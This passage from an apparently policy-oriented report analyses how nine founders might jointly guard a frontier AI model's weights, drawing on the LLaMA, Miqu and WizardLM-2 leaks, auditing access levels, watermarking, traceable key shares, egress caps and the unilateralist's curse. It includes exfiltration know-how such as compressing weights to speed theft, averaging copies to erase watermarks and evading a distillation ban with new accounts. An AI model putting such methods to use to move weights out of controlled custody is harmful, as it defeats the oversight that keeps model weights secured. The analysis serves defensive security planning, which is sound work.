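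Changing the weights would solve only some of the nine founders' problems with a split model. If a founder left the project, its old layers would stop matching the others within about a minute. If a spy stole one founder's part in March and another's in June, the two wouldn't fit together. But Long and his co-authors assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls a tiny share of the computers, which they estimate at between 0.001 and 1 per cent. One founder of nine might control 11 per cent, and five acting together would hold up-to-date parts that already fit. If all the stages ran in a single American data centre, the host could copy them all between two changes of the weights.

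The researchers also warn that their method prevents people from inspecting the weights or disabling the model. Founders who wanted independent safety tests would need to make an exception and assemble a complete, readable copy of the model for the testers.

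## Copies lawfully held for research, testing and hosting

Other people besides safety testers have good reasons to ask for readable weights. Researchers want them in order to study how a model works inside. A cloud company that serves the model to customers usually needs them in its machines' memory. Governments want to run the model on secret material they would not send to a company's servers. Engineers need the weights to make cheaper versions by fine-tuning or by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four bits, so a quantised copy is cheaper to run and easier to carry away.

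If the founders approve such a request, the recipient has an authorised copy. If the recipient then keeps the file after the work is over, or loses control of it, the model leaves joint custody without anyone breaking the keys.

### Recent arrangements

Many outsiders who test leading models never get the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that voluntary external audits had, as far as was publicly known, relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. Such an auditor could distil the model but has no copy of the weights to keep.

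OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. OpenAI describes Venado as a shared resource for the country's nuclear security laboratories, which include Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The weights are presumably on site, since a classified network is cut off from the internet. Whether the laboratory's staff can read them depends on how OpenAI protects them in memory.

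The Information reported in March 2026 that Apple's deal with Google gives it "complete access" to Gemini in Apple's own data centres and lets it use Gemini to produce smaller models. According to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026), Apple can have Gemini perform tasks and explain its reasoning, then train the smaller models on the results. This is distillation with permission, and it uses reasoning that ordinary customers rarely see. "Complete access" might mean that Apple has the weights file or just that it has unrestricted use of the model. Either way, some of Gemini's capability ends up in models that run on Apple's devices without an internet connection.

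### After the vote

A quorum controls the key, but a recipient who already has readable weights doesn't need it. The founders could encrypt their own file again under a new key, or raise the threshold from six to nine, and the recipient's copy would still run. Any four founders could have blocked the transfer, but once it has happened, even all nine can't undo it. Each recipient, like the host, becomes a new group of one in the access structure, able to use the weights without anyone else's approval.

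Under the Forethought plan, giving a testing laboratory a copy could easily be treated as ordinary business. It should probably need the stricter vote that the plan requires for a release, because the founders can't recall the copy any more than they can recall a public release.

The number of holders also tends to grow. A fine-tuned version is a new file with most of the original's capability, and the team that made it may regard it as their own work. Training software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, in case of a crash. An old checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model but lack its training to refuse dangerous requests.

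Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the model in a given year, independently of the others. With five holders, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent. If each of the five passes a version to seven other teams, there are 40 holders and the chance is 33 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, but a few careless holders would be enough to make a leak likely.

### LLaMA

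On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, and that this held back work on problems such as bias and false statements. Under the terms in Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence covered noncommercial research, and Meta would decide case by case whether to admit academics, industrial laboratories, and people affiliated with governments or civil society. Approved applicants could download the model files and run them on their own machines.

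The leak took about a week. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone uploaded a torrent of the model to the forum 4chan on 3 March. People who use a torrent download pieces of the file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reports that several torrents soon circulated, and that someone proposed adding a link to one on Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

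Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement published in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices (Fortune, 2023).

Meta tried to remove copies. On the AI model-hosting site Hugging Face, staff member osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked for a page to be taken down. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) told GitHub to cut off access to Meta's material through a repository called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to llama-dl and 402 related repositories.

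None of this could affect the torrents or the copies people had already downloaded. On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the torrent had made the full model available to anyone, without monitoring or oversight. They complained that LLaMA would write a note that posed as someone's son and asked for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used to stop the model from spreading publicly, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted sandbox instead.

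The last question matters most for joint custody. Meta had vetted its applicants and bound them by a licence, but it had given each of them a complete, readable file. Better vetting might have delayed the leak, but with that many recipients it probably wouldn't have prevented one.

### Miqu

That July, Meta launched a successor, Llama 2, and offered its weights for general download. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, the French AI company Mistral retrained Llama 2. At least one of those customers received a quantised version with a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, later said that the company had distributed the model "quite openly".

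VentureBeat reports that around 28 January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and that a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the prompt format matched Mistral's and guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised". In early tests described by The Decoder, the model mostly equalled or beat Mistral's strongest open model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher.

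Mensch soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. He did not explain how Mistral had identified the customer, so the leak isn't good evidence that the watermark worked.

Mistral left the files online. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand a takedown. In the Hugging Face discussion that followed, *Might consider attribution*, users reported that people had converted the quantised weights back to 16 bits several times. One pointed out that the conversions were worse than the originals, and another that anyone could still train on them. A third was running the model without a graphics processor, on a server rented for $30 a month.

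Mistral could be relaxed about the Miqu leak because it had already improved on that model. The nine founders might care a great deal about an old checkpoint if their newest model were far ahead of everyone else's. A founder also votes on whether to trust an institution, but it was one employee of a Mistral customer who leaked Miqu.

### What testers need the weights for

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need white-box access, meaning full access to the system's weights and internal workings. With the weights, an auditor can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use them to search for prompts that make the model fail. An auditor can also change the model's activations directly, which can expose failures that nobody has found a prompt for.

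Fine-tuning is another important test, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests may leave the underlying ability in place, and a little further training on harmful examples can bring it back. An auditor who can only send prompts might therefore miss abilities that a thief could easily recover.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose the auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. A thousand test conversations might turn up no examples, but the next could still contain one. If the model's activations carry no trace of the user's politics, that is stronger evidence, though the methods for checking this are still imperfect.

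*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious about how much access to require. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, measure how the system behaves in practice, and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. Auditors can also borrow from white-box methods without the target's weights. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing attacks on an open model and then trying them on the closed one.

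The case for white-box tests seems strong for a model valuable enough to need nine keyholders, because a prompt-only audit can't measure the capabilities that fine-tuning would bring back.

These tests require running certain operations on the weights, which an auditor can do without owning a copy. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Can the auditor copy the weights? |
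|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | No |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities | No |
| De facto white-box | Run gradient attacks, study activations and fine-tune, all through an interface | No, if the interface works as intended |
| White-box | Do all of this with unrestricted access | Yes |

### Testing without taking a copy

De facto white-box access is the middle option. In one version, the developer gives auditors a mock model and mock data to work with freely. The auditors use these to write their tests, then submit the tests to run on the real model.

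The interface has to control what the tests return. Casper and colleagues warn that someone who sees the product of a weight and the activation it multiplies may be able to reconstruct the weight. For example, if a test reports an activation of 3 and a product of 18, the weight is 6. They consider it an open research problem to design a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface.

The founders could instead bring auditors to the model, in a controlled facility that no file leaves. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. They think such facilities, together with confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level a developer's own employees pose. That may be optimistic for an international project, since a confidentiality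 agreement does little to stop an inspector whose government wants the file.

A limit on outgoing data would help more. If all the auditors' results had to fit into 10 megabytes a day, smuggling out a 140-gigabyte file would take 14,000 days, or about 38 years. Quantising the file to four bits first would cut that to under ten years. A host that serves millions of customers can't work under such a tight limit, but a testing facility can, because test reports are short.

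### Keys for verified hardware

Some recipients will insist on working in their own buildings. The founders can still avoid giving them readable weights if the recipients' machines have a trusted execution environment. The chip in such a machine creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one inside and includes the public one in its attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Each founder checks the attestation and uses the public key to encrypt its share of the key that decrypts the weights. Once six shares arrive, the chip combines them and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

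This arrangement also makes an expiry date enforceable, whereas a recipient with a readable file can only promise to delete it. Because the recipient could turn back their clock, the program can count answers instead, as under the gateway's daily allowance, and wipe the key when an approval runs out. Each request for approval would include a new random number that the reply must repeat, so the recipient couldn't reuse an old approval.

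An inventory would record each copy's holder, location, purpose and end date, along with a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so the inventory would also have to record which model each version came from. This would help honest holders keep track of old checkpoints, but it would not reveal copies made in secret.

### Marks that trace a copy

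If a copy leaks, a watermark in the weights can help the founders show that it is theirs. But whoever can detect the mark might also be able to remove it, so the founders may not want any one member to be able to detect it alone. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) presents a way to split the power to verify the mark, designed for groups such as hospitals that train a model together without pooling their data. In the paper's example, any three of five hospitals can verify the mark, but two can't.

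The secret is a random list of numbers, τ, with one number for each weight. During training, the participants repeatedly nudge the weights slightly in the direction of τ. To test a suspect model with weights θ, they calculate

z = (cos(θ, τ) − μ) / σ

where cos(θ, τ) measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The numbers μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of this measure for unmarked models and random lists. Bakr and colleagues count a model as marked if z is at least 4. An unmarked model would reach that by chance about three times in 100,000. In one of their tests σ was about 0.01, so a similarity of just 0.04 was enough.

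The participants split τ with Shamir's scheme and can run the test without reassembling it. For example, a model might have two weights and a mark τ = (3, −1) that any two of three members can verify. If we ignore the modular arithmetic, the dealer picks a random pair, say (1, 2), and adds it to τ once to get the first member's share, (4, 1), and twice to get the second's, (5, 3).

Suppose the suspect model's weights are (2, 1). Each member multiplies the weights by the matching numbers in its share and adds the results. The first gets 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9, and the second gets 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13. Doubling the first result and subtracting the second gives 5, the number the test needs. Using τ directly would give the same number, since 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, but neither member has learned τ.

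Bakr and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with 4 to 128 participants. At the strength they recommend, the mark reduced accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points. When each participant instead embedded a separate mark in the shared model, the marks were too weak to detect with 16 or more participants. The shared mark survived four-bit quantisation, the removal of 90 per cent of the weights, and fine-tuning on up to 20 per cent of the training data, unless the attacker accepted a large loss of accuracy. Distillation reliably removed it, because the student has new weights.

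The researchers have not tested the method on large language models, and they assume that everyone follows the rules during training. In the nine-member example, a dishonest contractor could keep a checkpoint from before the marking began. Each founder's share of τ would contain as many numbers as the model has weights. The test requires the suspect model's weights, so it would work on a file posted to 4chan but not on a copy that a ministry runs privately.

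A mark that is the same in every copy shows where the model came from but not who leaked it. To find the leaker, the founders would have to mark each recipient's copy differently. Recipients could then weaken the marks by averaging their copies. If each copy scores z = 12 for its own mark, an average of four copies scores about 3 for each mark, which is below the threshold.

Marking each copy individually can also throw suspicion on the wrong party. If the host prepares all the marked copies, it can leak the one meant for the Netherlands and let the Dutch take the blame. The founders would need to prepare each copy inside protected hardware, so that only its recipient ever has it.

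### Tracing a sold share

Traceable secret sharing, which Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced in 2021, deals with a keyholder who sells a share. The seller might hide the share inside a program that takes the missing shares from the buyer and returns the secret. Investigators who obtain the program try to identify whose share it contains.

The two-of-three example from the first section shows how this can work. The secret is 7, and the keyholders at x = 1, 2 and 3 have the shares 10, 2 and 5. Investigators who have the second keyholder's share enter the correct value, 2, and the program returns 7. They then enter 3 instead. If the program contains the first keyholder's share, the line now runs through 10 and 3, and the answer changes to 6. If it contains the third keyholder's share, the answer changes to 10. A practical scheme also has to handle programs that sometimes give wrong answers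 and people who try to frame an innocent keyholder.

For the nine founders, this could discourage a member from selling its share of the key. It doesn't help with authorised copies, because readable weights contain no trace of the shares that unlocked them. Any six founders who combine their shares get the same key, so a leaked key doesn't show which six were involved either.

### Proving deletion

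When a project ends, the founders will want proof that the recipient has deleted its copy. They can get good evidence about a single device. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed a method for small devices in which the inspector fills the whole memory with random data, which can't be compressed, then checks that the device can reproduce it. A one-terabyte drive still holding a 140-gigabyte model would have room for only 860 gigabytes of the random data and would fail. The inspector has to know the drive's true capacity and disconnect it from other machines, or the recipient could store the rest of the data elsewhere.

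Passing the test shows that this drive no longer holds the model, but someone could have copied the file to another drive earlier. To rule that out, the founders would need a complete record of what had happened to the file since the recipient first got it, and the recipient usually controls the machines that would store that record. The founders also can't realistically search every building that might contain a copy, because the file fits on a drive the size of a phone.

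Deletion is easier to prove if the recipient never had readable weights. When four founders refuse to renew an approval and the chip wipes its key, every encrypted copy the recipient holds becomes useless, including forgotten backups. The founders still have to trust the chip's report that it wiped the key, and trust that nobody extracted the key or the weights earlier. With a readable copy, even an honest recipient may not be sure it has deleted everything, because backup systems copy files automatically and staff leave with copies on their laptops.

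## One party publishing the weights

A founder with a readable copy of the weights can also publish it. This takes far fewer resources than running the model, because the founder needs only the weights file, a description of the architecture and an internet connection. People who download the model run it on their own computers, so a state too small to run a frontier model for its own population could still release one worldwide.

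### Who can publish alone

A founder acting alone needs a readable copy of the weights to publish the model, because its share of the key is not enough to decrypt them. If it published its share, anyone with the encrypted file would need five more shares instead of six, and the other founders could respond by encrypting the weights under a new key.

The most direct way for a party to get the weights is to host the model. Forethought's draft treaty puts half the project's computing power in the US and half on the territory of other founders. This limits American control, but any state that hosts the unlocked model, potentially all nine, could publish it.

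A state might obtain the weights without being a willing partner in hosting the model. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies with shareholders around the world develop AGI. He notes that if the US broke its side of the agreement, other governments could, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running there might get readable weights.

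A founder or contractor may also have an earlier copy from training or testing. Publishing even an old copy could do a lot of harm if nothing as capable was already public.

A founder may also have contributed a checkpoint. Suppose a national AI company gives the project its best model as a starting point. The project trains the model further and encrypts the result, but the company still has the original file. Forethought's draft treaty gives the project ownership of the work it does, including the resulting models. That wording would not clearly cover a model the company had built beforehand, so the company might have a legal right to publish it as well as the means.

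### The vote and the means

Forethought gives two versions of the rule for releasing weights. The main text requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes, which members hold in proportion to their equity.

The US would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale, partly to companies, which get no vote. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the US would have 67.5 per cent of the vote (52 of 77). It could then approve a release alone under the draft treaty, but would still need five other founders under the main text.

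Under either wording, the parties that can approve a release differ from those that can carry one out. Six founders other than the US have enough key shares to unlock the weights, but they hold at most 15 per cent of the equity, which is too little to approve a release. An American host that loses the vote can still copy the weights from its own machines.

Punishing a host for publishing the weights would also be difficult. The draft treaty treats enforcement as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes, so the US could use its 52 per cent to block any penalty against itself. A small founder that published the weights would not have enough votes to do the same.

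### Limits on outgoing data

Egress limiting, the cap on outgoing data suggested above for testing facilities, can also protect a data centre that serves customers, though the cap has to be looser. If only 10 gigabytes leave the data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026).

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day. Moving the file would take

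1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days.

Without a cap, a line that carries 10 gigabits a second would move the same file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work which found that compression to about one bit per weight is likely feasible, if the thief can retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. A one-terabyte file at 16 bits per weight holds 500 billion weights, which would take up 62.5 gigabytes at one bit each.

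| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1,000 GB) | Compressed file (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a line of 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 GB a day | 10 days | 15 hours |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 6 days |
| 1 GB a day | 2.7 years | 2 months |

These times assume the thief uses the whole allowance. An outside hacker would have to leave room for customers' answers to avoid notice, so the theft would take longer.

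A tight cap also restricts legitimate use. At 17 bits per token, 10 gigabytes a day carry fewer than five billion tokens, or about 2.4 million answers of 2,000 tokens each. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests sending less data per answer by running the same weaker model inside and outside the protected area. Both copies predict the next token, and the inner one sends only what the outer one needs to correct its prediction. If the weaker model gives "Canberra" a probability of 95 per cent, confirming it takes about 0.07 bits on average with efficient coding. "Sydney", at 5 per cent, would take 4.3 bits.

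In Redwood Research's most optimistic case, the average falls to 0.1 bits per token. The same 10 gigabytes would then carry 800 billion tokens a day, close to the trillion assumed above for a busy international service. The post estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that such a limit could cheaply stop anyone from extracting the weights unless they get past the building's physical security. It puts the chance of the weaker claim, that serious work on compression and upload limits would be a useful line of defence, at about 60 per cent.

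At least one company already uses such limits. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists them among the measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and aimed its security measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

Other checks can make the outgoing line harder to abuse. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message leave only if it answers an incoming request. A host could get around this rule by sending requests to itself, though the cap would still slow it down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that applications reach the model only through a narrow, hardened interface.

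### The host and the door

The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. A fast drive that writes two gigabytes a second could copy the one-terabyte file in just over eight minutes.

The most detailed plan for preventing this is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026. It is designed to withstand an attack by 1,000 skilled people with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The weights stay in enclaves, isolated networks that each sit in a single building, with a hardware cap on outgoing data. Transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted drives. Two authorised people must be present at all times in areas that hold protected information.

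Thiergart and colleagues designed these rules for a company that wants to keep its own secrets. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site manager accredits the building. An international project that copied this would let the host approve its own security. Two American employees acting on orders from Washington would also satisfy the two-person rule. The founders would need to accredit the site jointly, choose each pair from different countries, and build the data cap so that the host couldn't replace it unnoticed.

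Foreign inspectors could still do little if the host sent in soldiers. They could raise an alarm, and another founder could use its kill switch, but the first full copy would be ready in about eight minutes.

Encrypted processing inside a trusted execution environment would help more, because the host would have nothing readable to copy. The SL5 design builds this protection into the AI chips, which also encrypt the data they send one another and run only code with an approved digital signature. For joint custody, six founders should have to sign that code. Otherwise, the host's engineers could approve a program that exports the weights.

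Current chips do not provide this level of security. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that commercial suppliers do not plan for physical attacks, which a host is best placed to try. Someone might also combine permitted operations in a way that leaks the weights. Chip makers need years to develop new protections, and the task force behind the draft hopes to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

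### The unilateralist's curse

If the hardware fails and several founders can publish the weights, the chance that one of them will can be surprisingly high, even if every founder cares only about the common good (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). Each founder estimates the value of a release with some error, and the most optimistic founder decides the outcome because one release is enough.

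If each of N parties has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful release worthwhile, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of nine founders independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. The chance that six or more do is about one in 870,000. Requiring six of nine votes would almost eliminate this error, but only if no founder can publish without the vote.

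Bostrom and colleagues also derive p from the size of the errors. In their example, the true value of an action is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action is good. With four parties, there is about an even chance that someone acts. With nine, the chance is 79 per cent.

Real founders would not judge independently, because they would read the same intelligence reports and react to the same crises. If all nine always agreed, the chance of a release would be 5 per cent with or without a vote. As a milder case, suppose that one time in ten there is a crisis in which each founder has a 32 per cent chance of favouring release, and that otherwise the chance is 2 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent. Compared with independent judgement, the chance that at least one founder favours release falls to 25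 per cent, but the chance that six do so rises to about one in 290.

If the threat of penalties deters four in five would-be publishers, each founder's chance of publishing falls to 1 per cent. The other figure doesn't change, because penalties don't apply to a release that the founders approve by vote.

| Assumption | At least one founder publishes alone | Six or more favour release |
|---|---|---|
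| Independent judgements, 5% each | 37% | 1 in 870,000 |
| All nine always agree | 5% | 5% |
| Shared crises, 5% on average | 25% | 1 in 290 |
| Independent, but penalties deter four in five | 9% | 1 in 870,000 |
| Independent, but only two founders have copies | 10% | 1 in 870,000 |

The 5 per cent is an assumption, but the comparison suggests that limiting the number of readable copies can reduce the risk about as much as strong penalties. It may also be more reliable, since penalties may not deter a government that believes it is saving the world from tyranny. The risk also returns with each new model. If the judgements were made afresh and independently each time, the 37 per cent would grow to about 90 per cent over five generations.

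Founders who understand the curse could correct for it. If a founder thinks a release is slightly beneficial but the other eight have had the chance and declined, their restraint is evidence that the founder is wrong. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, two parties do best if each acts only when it estimates the action's value at more than 0.54, and four do best with a threshold of 1. Bostrom and colleagues also propose that the parties follow a majority vote.

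They recognise that one party might not defer to the others. In one of their examples, five nations could each carry out a project to cool the planet, and one of them wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It might be fair to exclude that nation from the vote. In joint custody, a host excluded from the vote would still have the model in its data centre.

### Why a founder might publish

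Some people would publish on principle. Bostrom and colleagues describe how staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. They thought nuclear secrecy let a security elite decide policy without public scrutiny, and that ending this secrecy mattered more than the help it would give countries that wanted the bomb. An official with access to the founders' model might make the same argument about AGI.

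Fear of a rival can also lead someone to share what they had meant to keep secret. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then he could not take the information back.

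A founder could similarly fear its own partners. Forethought warns that countries without a say in AGI could be totally disempowered. If a founder expected the US to take the data centres and keep the model, it might publish the weights first so that no single state had a monopoly. This would help most if other countries had the computers to run the model. Otherwise the US would keep much of its advantage.

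The founders' commercial incentives probably differ. The eight smaller founders would each own less than 2 per cent of the project on average, so if a release wiped out the project's revenue, the US would lose about 28 times as much as a typical smaller founder. A small founder might even gain if its companies could build products on a free model. Bostrom argues that wide ownership of an AI company gives powerful people a personal reason to protect its property rights. By the same logic, larger stakes would give the smaller founders more reason to keep the weights secret.

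### Publication as a threat

A founder might gain more from threatening to publish the weights than from publishing them. Forethought's list of ways to persuade the US to join a shared project includes a threat by other democracies to sell model weights to China. Inside the project, a founder could threaten to publish the weights if the US seized the data centres. Extending the threat from selling to publishing is an inference, as are the numerical examples below.

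The threat is credible only if the founder would still want to carry it out after a seizure. That requires

m > h + c

where m is what the founder gains by ending the monopoly, h is the harm it expects to suffer from a worldwide release, and c is the cost of any penalties. If m is 10, h is 6 and c is 2, it publishes. If the model could help terrorists start a pandemic and h is 15, it doesn't, and the US can ignore the threat. So the threat tends to be weakest for the most dangerous models, unless the founder fears American domination even more.

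Penalties make the problem worse. A high c discourages rash releases in normal times, but it also makes the threat less believable after a seizure. The founders could agree to waive the penalties if the US had clearly seized the model, though they might disagree about what counts as a seizure.

A threat to publish the weights can deter the US from seizing the model even if it might not be carried out. Suppose the US would gain 10 from a monopoly and lose 15 if someone published. It would then expect to gain from seizing the model only if the chance of publication were below 40 per cent. One founder with a 10 per cent chance of following through would not deter it. Eight founders with copies and independent 10 per cent chances would, because the chance that at least one published would be 57 per cent. Giving more founders copies makes a mistaken release more likely, but it can also hold the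 coalition together by strengthening this deterrent. Forethought adds that its plan requires fairly little of the US, so threats might not need to be especially credible.

A founder could use a commitment device to make a threat to publish the weights more credible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft devices, which change someone's incentives, from hard ones, which remove options. A public promise to publish would be soft, since a government could still break it and accept the political damage. A hard device might be a computer that publishes the weights unless officials send it a code every day.

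A power cut could cause such a machine to publish the weights. People could also act on false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real seizure is 1 per cent a year, and the chance of a cyberattack, maintenance failure or diplomatic row that looks like one is 5 per cent a year. Even if the founders detected every real seizure, about five in six alarms would be false. But a founder that waited to be sure might find that the US had already taken its copy.

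A founder with no copy could claim to have one, but bluffing creates other risks. If the US called the bluff, the founder's later threats would be less credible. If the US believed the claim, it might hack or raid the founder to destroy the copy, or seize the data centres sooner.

The larger objection is that the threat works best with readable copies outside the lock, which joint custody is supposed to prevent. A safer option is for the founders to store encrypted copies of the model in several countries. If the US seized its data centres, any six of the other eight founders could unlock a copy and run it on the project's machines outside America. This would end the monopoly without giving the weights to everyone, and no single founder could do it in a panic. Bostrom also mentions letting a set number of parties together disable important AI hardware remotely. Both seem better deterrents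 than publication, because the founders could stop using them once the dispute was over.

### The dispute over open weights

When each party can release a model alone, the unilateralist's curse leads to too many releases. Some releases may still be beneficial, though, and a voting rule can block them. If publishing an older model would be beneficial and each of nine founders independently had a 70 per cent chance of recognising this, there would be a 27 per cent chance that it fell short of the six votes needed. Bostrom and colleagues treat such obstruction as the same problem in reverse.

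Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history doesn't clearly favour deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateralism helped. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. For an AI model, that would mean asking people outside the nine founding states.

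One argument for open weights is that they spread power more widely. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open models spread decisions about acceptable AI behaviour among more people, reduce market concentration, and support research that needs access to a model's internals. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the US government also backs open-weight models, partly because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier and organisations can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere.

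Kapoor and colleagues think critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They reviewed studies of misuse in early 2024, when models were far less capable, and found too little evidence to estimate marginal risk well.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, are more worried about future models. They accept that openness has brought large benefits, but argue that for some highly capable models the risk of extreme harm may outweigh the benefits. They suggest that developers could get some of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access or releasing a model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the value of open weights for research and for people with fewer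 resources, but cautions that users can run such models outside any monitored environment, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace.

Even some companies that favour openness have become more cautious. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had published several generations of its models, wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

Much of the disagreement depends on how far a model is ahead of what is already public. Publishing one that is slightly better than existing open models adds little risk, and the research benefits could easily justify it. The founders' model is supposed to be well ahead of every competitor, so by Kapoor and colleagues' own test, its marginal risk could be high. But releasing a model that far ahead would also do more to break a monopoly than releasing a weaker one. People could therefore reasonably disagree about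 releasing it, depending on whether they fear a pandemic or a dictatorship more.

Founders who vote to publish can first give software companies time to fix weaknesses the model has found, and health agencies time to prepare. A founder planning to publish alone would find it hard to give this warning, because it would also give the other founders a chance to stop the release.

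## How far each loss can be reversed

After a loss, the nine founders have to find out whether they can stop more of the capability from leaving, destroy the existing copies, or limit what people do with them, and whether the loss will matter less with time. The answers can differ a lot for a single leak. If the project closes a distiller's accounts, for example, the distiller stops getting new training data but keeps the student model it has already trained.

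### Stopping the leak

Distillation is gradual, so early detection limits the loss. At Alibaba's average of 1.6 million exchanges a day with Claude, a ban after ten days would have left the company with about 16 million exchanges instead of 151 million. But this assumes the ban would have held, and Alibaba got around an actual ban by moving to a second pool of accounts. A distiller that loses access can also keep improving its student model through reinforcement learning.

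A leak of weights gives away the whole model at once. After a tester or founder has a complete, readable file, the other founders can only keep later models from that party. To do that, they have to know which party it was, and a published file may carry no mark they can use to identify it.

The attack on the final layer has been the easiest leak to stop, because OpenAI and Google could change their own APIs. The changes stopped customers who had not finished extracting the layer from doing so, though someone may still find a different attack.

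### Recalling a published model

Several developers have published a model and then withdrawn it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, whose largest version has 141 billion weights and came close to a GPT-4 model of the time in their own tests. Microsoft deleted it a few hours later because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again. One copy, on Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page, was still up in July 2026 and had been downloaded 9,808 times in the previous month.

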